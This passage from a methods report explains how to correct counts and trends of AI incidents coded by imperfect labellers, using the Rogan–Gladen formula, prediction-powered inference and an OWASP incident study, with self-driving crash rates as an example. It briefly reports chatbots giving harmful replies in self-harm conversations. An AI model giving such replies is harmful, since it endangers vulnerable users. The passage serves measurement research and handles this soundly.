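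- **Repeat analyses.** The team runs its main findings again with other capable models and reasonable prompts, all chosen in advance, and publishes every result.
- **Outside evidence.** For some incidents, the team checks the codes against court findings, vendors' records or completed investigations.

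## From coded reports to counts and trends

A coder can be right about most reports and still produce a badly wrong total. In the second year, the invented hospital's coder was right about 90% of reports. But she wrongly coded 90 reports as serious and missed only 10 that were, so her count of serious reports was 80 too high.

Finding all 100 miscoded reports would mean recoding the whole archive. Correcting the total takes much less work, because an analyst only needs to know how often each kind of error occurs. People can measure this with an audit sample, a random set of reports that they code carefully themselves.

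### Working back from the error rates

The observed share is made up of the serious reports that the coder caught and the other reports that she flagged by mistake:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

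For the hospital's published shares of 11.5% and 18%, it recovers the true 10% in both years:

- Year 1: (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 10%
- Year 2: (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for labels from language models.

#### When the formula fails

Correcting counts with error rates measured in an earlier period can make a false trend larger. If the hospital applied its first-year error rates to the second year's 18%, it would get 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%, and a false rise of 57% would become a false doubling.

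Error rates can also differ between groups in the same year. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the better one as worse in this subject. A database that compares companies, languages or years therefore needs separate error rates for each one it compares.

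The error rates are themselves estimates. If the hospital's audit put the first year's specificity at 0.93 instead of 0.95, the formula would give 7% instead of 10%. An error of this size would not be unusual, because a random audit of 400 reports would include about 360 that aren't serious, enough to measure specificity only to within about 2.3 percentage points.

Inaccurate coders make the problem worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.2, and a one-point error in the observed share becomes a five-point error in the corrected share. Fiedler recommends publishing J alongside any corrected result.

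The formula gives an impossible negative share when a coder flags fewer reports than her false-alarm rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar, and set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share was below the model's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That rate came from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an automated judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations. The formula can't estimate how many defects the judge missed, because there are no flags to scale up.

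Counts of rare categories are the hardest to correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a case where 1 in 1,000 items breaks a rule. If a model finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, about half of its flags are wrong and the measured share is 90% too high. An audit of 400 items would probably contain no false alarms and so miss the problem.

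### Subtracting the errors found in an audit

Another method directly measures how far the model's total is off, without using sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any machine-learning system whose output is plentiful but imperfect. For a simple share, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

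Suppose a model labels 900 of 5,000 reports (18%) as serious. Both the model and careful human coders then code a separate random sample of 400 reports.

| | Model: serious | Model: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: serious | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| People: not serious | 28 | 316 | 344 |
| Total | 72 | 328 | 400 |

The model wrongly adds 28 reports (7%) and misses 12 (3%), so its share is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from the model's 18% gives an estimate of 14%.

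The margin of error depends on how much the model's errors vary in the audit and how much its labels vary in the full set:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.0984 / 400 + 0.1476 / 5,000) = 3.3 percentage points

The 0.0984 is the variance of the errors, and the 0.1476 is the variance of the labels. If the hospital used only the 400 hand-coded reports, it would also get 14%, with a margin of 3.4 points. Coding another 5,000 reports with this model therefore gains almost nothing, because its errors vary nearly as much as the true codes do.

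A more accurate model would help much more. If it wrongly added only 1% of reports and missed only 1%, the margin would be about 1.7 points. Matching that margin by hand would mean coding roughly 1,600 reports.

The original method trusts the model's labels fully, which is wasteful when they are noisy. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give them a weight instead:

estimate = hand-coded share in the audit + weight × (model's share in the full set − model's share in the audit)

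A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight depends on how closely the model's labels correlate with the human ones. Here it is about 0.53, which cuts the margin to 2.7 points. That is as precise as coding about 640 reports by hand, so even this mediocre model improves the estimate if the analyst weights it properly.

| Method | Estimate | Margin (points) |
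|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 18% | 1.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the audit | 14% | 4.4 |
| Hand-coded audit alone | 14% | 3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14% | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 14% | 2.7 |

The uncorrected labels give the only wrong estimate, and their margin is by far the smallest because it covers sampling error but not miscoding. Rogan–Gladen has the widest margin here, but it still works if the auditors deliberately include extra serious reports, whereas including them would bias the simple subtraction.

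Measuring a trend requires more precision than estimating a single year. If the hospital ran this audit every year and used the best weight, the difference between two years would have a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points, so a rise from 14% to 17% could easily be chance.

### When some reports are more likely to be audited

A random audit mostly covers common categories. If the model puts only 50 of 5,000 reports in a category, a random sample of 400 would include about 4 of them. Design-based supervised learning lets auditors give some reports a higher chance of being picked, provided they know each report's chance. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for social scientists who use machine-made labels.

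Each report starts with the model's label, 1 for serious and 0 for not serious. (The full method first uses the audit to improve these predictions.) If auditors have coded the report, its value becomes:

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / chance of being audited

Suppose the 400 audited reports come from within the 5,000, so each report has an 8% chance of being audited. Every error found then stands for 12.5 errors in the full set. The 28 false alarms remove 350 reports from the model's 900, and the 12 missed cases add 150, giving 700, or 14% of the full set. Each audited false alarm gets a value of 1 − 12.5 = −11.5, which is meaningless for that report but makes the average correct.

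To study a rare category, the team could audit all 50 reports that the model flagged for it and 350 of the remaining 4,950. Each missed case found among the 350 would then count as about 14 cases. The team can't skip the unflagged reports, because the method requires every report to have some chance of selection. Otherwise, the audit wouldn't find any cases that the model missed.

Because the corrected values belong to individual reports, analysts can use them to compare companies or follow a trend. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for this, including the R package dsl and the Python package ppi_py.

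#### What the correction is worth in practice

Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, using 100 human labels and labels from Flan-UL2, an older language model. The table shows the typical error in the estimated share of a category, in percentage points.

| What the texts were coded for | Model's accuracy | Model's labels alone | 100 human labels alone | Both, with correction |
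|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The model's accuracy poorly predicted the error in the total. For emotion, the estimate from uncorrected labels was closer to the truth than the corrected estimate, because the model's mistakes happened to cancel out. But nobody could have known this without human labels, and the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time for emotion and less than 1% of the time for misinformation.

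*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when studying a real trend with a much better model. The study coded how speakers expressed solidarity with migrants. GPT-5 agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other. Yet uncorrected model labels exaggerated solidarity based on belonging to the same group, while human codes showed compassion was the more common basis. Design-based supervised learning came closer to the human pattern. Combining several models helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

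In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction brought false findings down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of the tests where there was no real difference still showed one, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. For a small database, a good hand-coded sample may be the better choice.

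Analysts can recover some precision by keeping the model's probabilities. A report that the model rates 60% likely to be serious contributes 0.6 instead of 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this can materially improve the precision of corrected estimates.

All these methods move the model's total towards the total the auditors would have found. If the auditors read only the newspaper story about the triage chatbot, they can't tell what caused the bad advice either, and the corrected total will reflect their guesses. The audit also needs reports that the team didn't use to improve its prompt, or the correction will be too small.

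### The OWASP incident study

The fullest attempt to correct counts of AI incidents comes from computer security. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models, largely by an expert vote. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by two members of the project, compares that vote with 6,639 coded incidents, 6,297 from software vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

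Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each assigned every incident to one of 20 categories or marked it as out of scope. Reviewers then measured precision, the share of incidents in a category that belong there, and found that it varied widely.

| Category | Precision |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that a model reads) | 93% |
| Cross-modal safety bypass (attacks through images, video or audio) | 44% |
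| Subversion of a model's safety training through fine-tuning | 33%, from a single check |
| Exposure of hidden instructions or context | 31% |
| Weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (numerical representations of text) | 13% |

At its simplest, the correction multiplies each count by precision and divides it by sensitivity. If the models file 100 incidents under vector databases, about 13 belong there. If they also find only half of the true cases, the real number is about 26. The study's statistical model treats both error rates as uncertain and draws 16,000 plausible combinations, so that each category gets a range of possible ranks. (One passage claims that low precision leads to large upward corrections, but low precision on its own can only lower a count. Low sensitivity raises it.)

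Precision is also harder to reuse than specificity, because it depends on how common a category is. In the hospital's first year, 70 of the 115 flagged reports were truly serious, a precision of 61%. If the true share of serious reports fell from 10% to 5%, precision would drop to 42% even if the coder's error rates stayed the same.

After correction, prompt injection ranked 12th by incidents (plausible range 4th to 18th), although experts had voted it first. Misinformation ranked 2nd by incidents and 13th in the vote. Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57). Better coding might not bring the rankings much closer. The study suggests that successful prompt injections are rarer in the record because companies defend against them, and that experts also voted for threats too new to have recorded incidents.

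#### What the correction could not recover

The corrected ranks for the AIAAIC incidents depend heavily on assumptions. Nobody checked precision on these incidents, so the model started by treating all precision values as equally likely. Nobody had measured sensitivity on them for 16 of the 20 categories either, so the model used a value of around 1%, which taken literally means there were about 100 true cases for every one found.

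Three categories overlapped so much that the human reviewers found them hard to separate too. A deepfake video that spreads political lies counts as misinformation, as a use of AI as a weapon, and as an attack through video. Measuring error rates can't fix this, because there is no single right answer to compare against. A team could instead report one combined total for the three categories.

The reference labels are another weak point. One reviewer decided all 1,200 labels, first without seeing the models' votes and then after seeing them. The first judgement differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final label differed in only 553 cases (46%). If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer at least 347 times after seeing it. Some of those changes were probably right, but anchoring could explain others, which would make the models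 look more precise than they are.

The study is also inconsistent about incidents that fit none of the 20 categories, such as a biased hiring tool. According to one part, the three models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents (36%) out of scope. According to another, the classifier behind the ranking never uses "out of scope", so every incident gets a category, although about 38% of the reference incidents belong in none.

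Both can be true only if there are two sets of labels, which is likely because the study scores the three-model ensemble separately from the classifier behind the ranking. But the study never identifies that classifier, and readers can't tell whether the precision figures describe it or the ensemble. This matters for the counts, because about 2,400 irrelevant incidents were either left out or spread across the categories.

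The study correctly concludes that a correction for sensitivity can't recover a category that the classifier never uses. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails too, because with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, it divides zero by zero. Auditing a random sample would still give an estimate of the category's share. If people found that 38% of the sample was out of scope, the estimate would be the classifier's 0% plus the 38% it missed. But the audit wouldn't show which incidents outside the sample to remove.

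Finally, the study compared four "frontier" models with the existing classifier, and none beat it. These models (Llama 405B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large) date from 2024 and 2025, and the first three make up the ensemble. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

### One record, thousands of harms

One record can describe many harms, so even perfectly coded records don't give a count of harms. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues counted each harmful conversation with a US user as one harm. In the AI Incident Database, their model found 2 matching records for 2024, which described 2 harms. For 2025, it found 12 records and estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

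Six of the 12 records concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three summarised a wider pattern. Two of the summaries account for almost the entire range of estimated harms. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, not how many received a harmful reply. The records rose sixfold and the estimated harms at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure measures how much more often chatbots failed.

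The OECD's monitor had different counts, with 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A database could prevent much of this confusion by recording whether each entry describes an event, a test or a pattern, and by keeping the number of people harmed in a separate field.

### Which harms get reported

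Before a harm can enter a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to collect the report and accept it as within scope. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these stages multiply. If half the cases pass each of the six stages, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each stage, 4.7% reach it, so the count triples with no change in the number of harms.

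Media attention affects several stages at once. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user can spread online within hours and prompt a public statement from the company. A credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may harm far more people without appearing in any article. Journalists also look for similar cases after a famous one, so a category can grow because reporters have learned to recognise it.

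Surveys can show how many incidents go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite US research from 2005 to 2017 suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, each complaint represents about 20 victims. A rise in the reporting rate from 4.8% to 6% would by itself increase complaints by a quarter.

### Crashes per million miles

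A growing count can also mean that more people are using a system. To tell whether the system is becoming more dangerous, an analyst has to divide the number of harms by a measure of use, which epidemiologists call exposure. Mengesha and colleagues combine the two trends into four classes.

| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
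| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the data can't settle the direction of either trend, the question is "unclassifiable".

Self-driving cars are their clearest example, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 | +90% |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | +228% |
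| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | −42% |

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but miles driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell and the class is "mitigating". This rate doesn't show whether these cars are safer than human drivers.

The mileage is the weakest part of the calculation. No source gave a total for 2025, so the researchers took an estimate of Waymo's total miles by December (170 million) and scaled it up by the company's share of the industry. For that share, they averaged Waymo's share of miles driven (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's.

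The conclusion still holds despite this problem. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles with a share of 49% and about 7.5 with a share of 68%, both below 9.4. The rate would have stayed level only if the cars had driven about 108 million miles in 2025, far less than any of these estimates. The researchers' simulation gives a 91% probability of "mitigating", based on their judgement that the mileage figures could be off by a factor of 1.5.

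The result for the chatbot question is also "mitigating", but with a probability of only 59%. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which US users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These shares come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so they probably overstate how often chatbots failed in ordinary ones. They are also based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT. Nobody could have estimated these totals, or detected the fall in the harmful share, from the 14 matching records in the AI Incident Database.

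Exposure is hardest to measure when harm is deliberate, because attackers don't report their failed attempts. The researchers could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In Verizon's data, confirmed breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Firm size was unknown for 648 breaches in the first year and 892 in the second, so the apparent fall at large firms could easily come from missing data.
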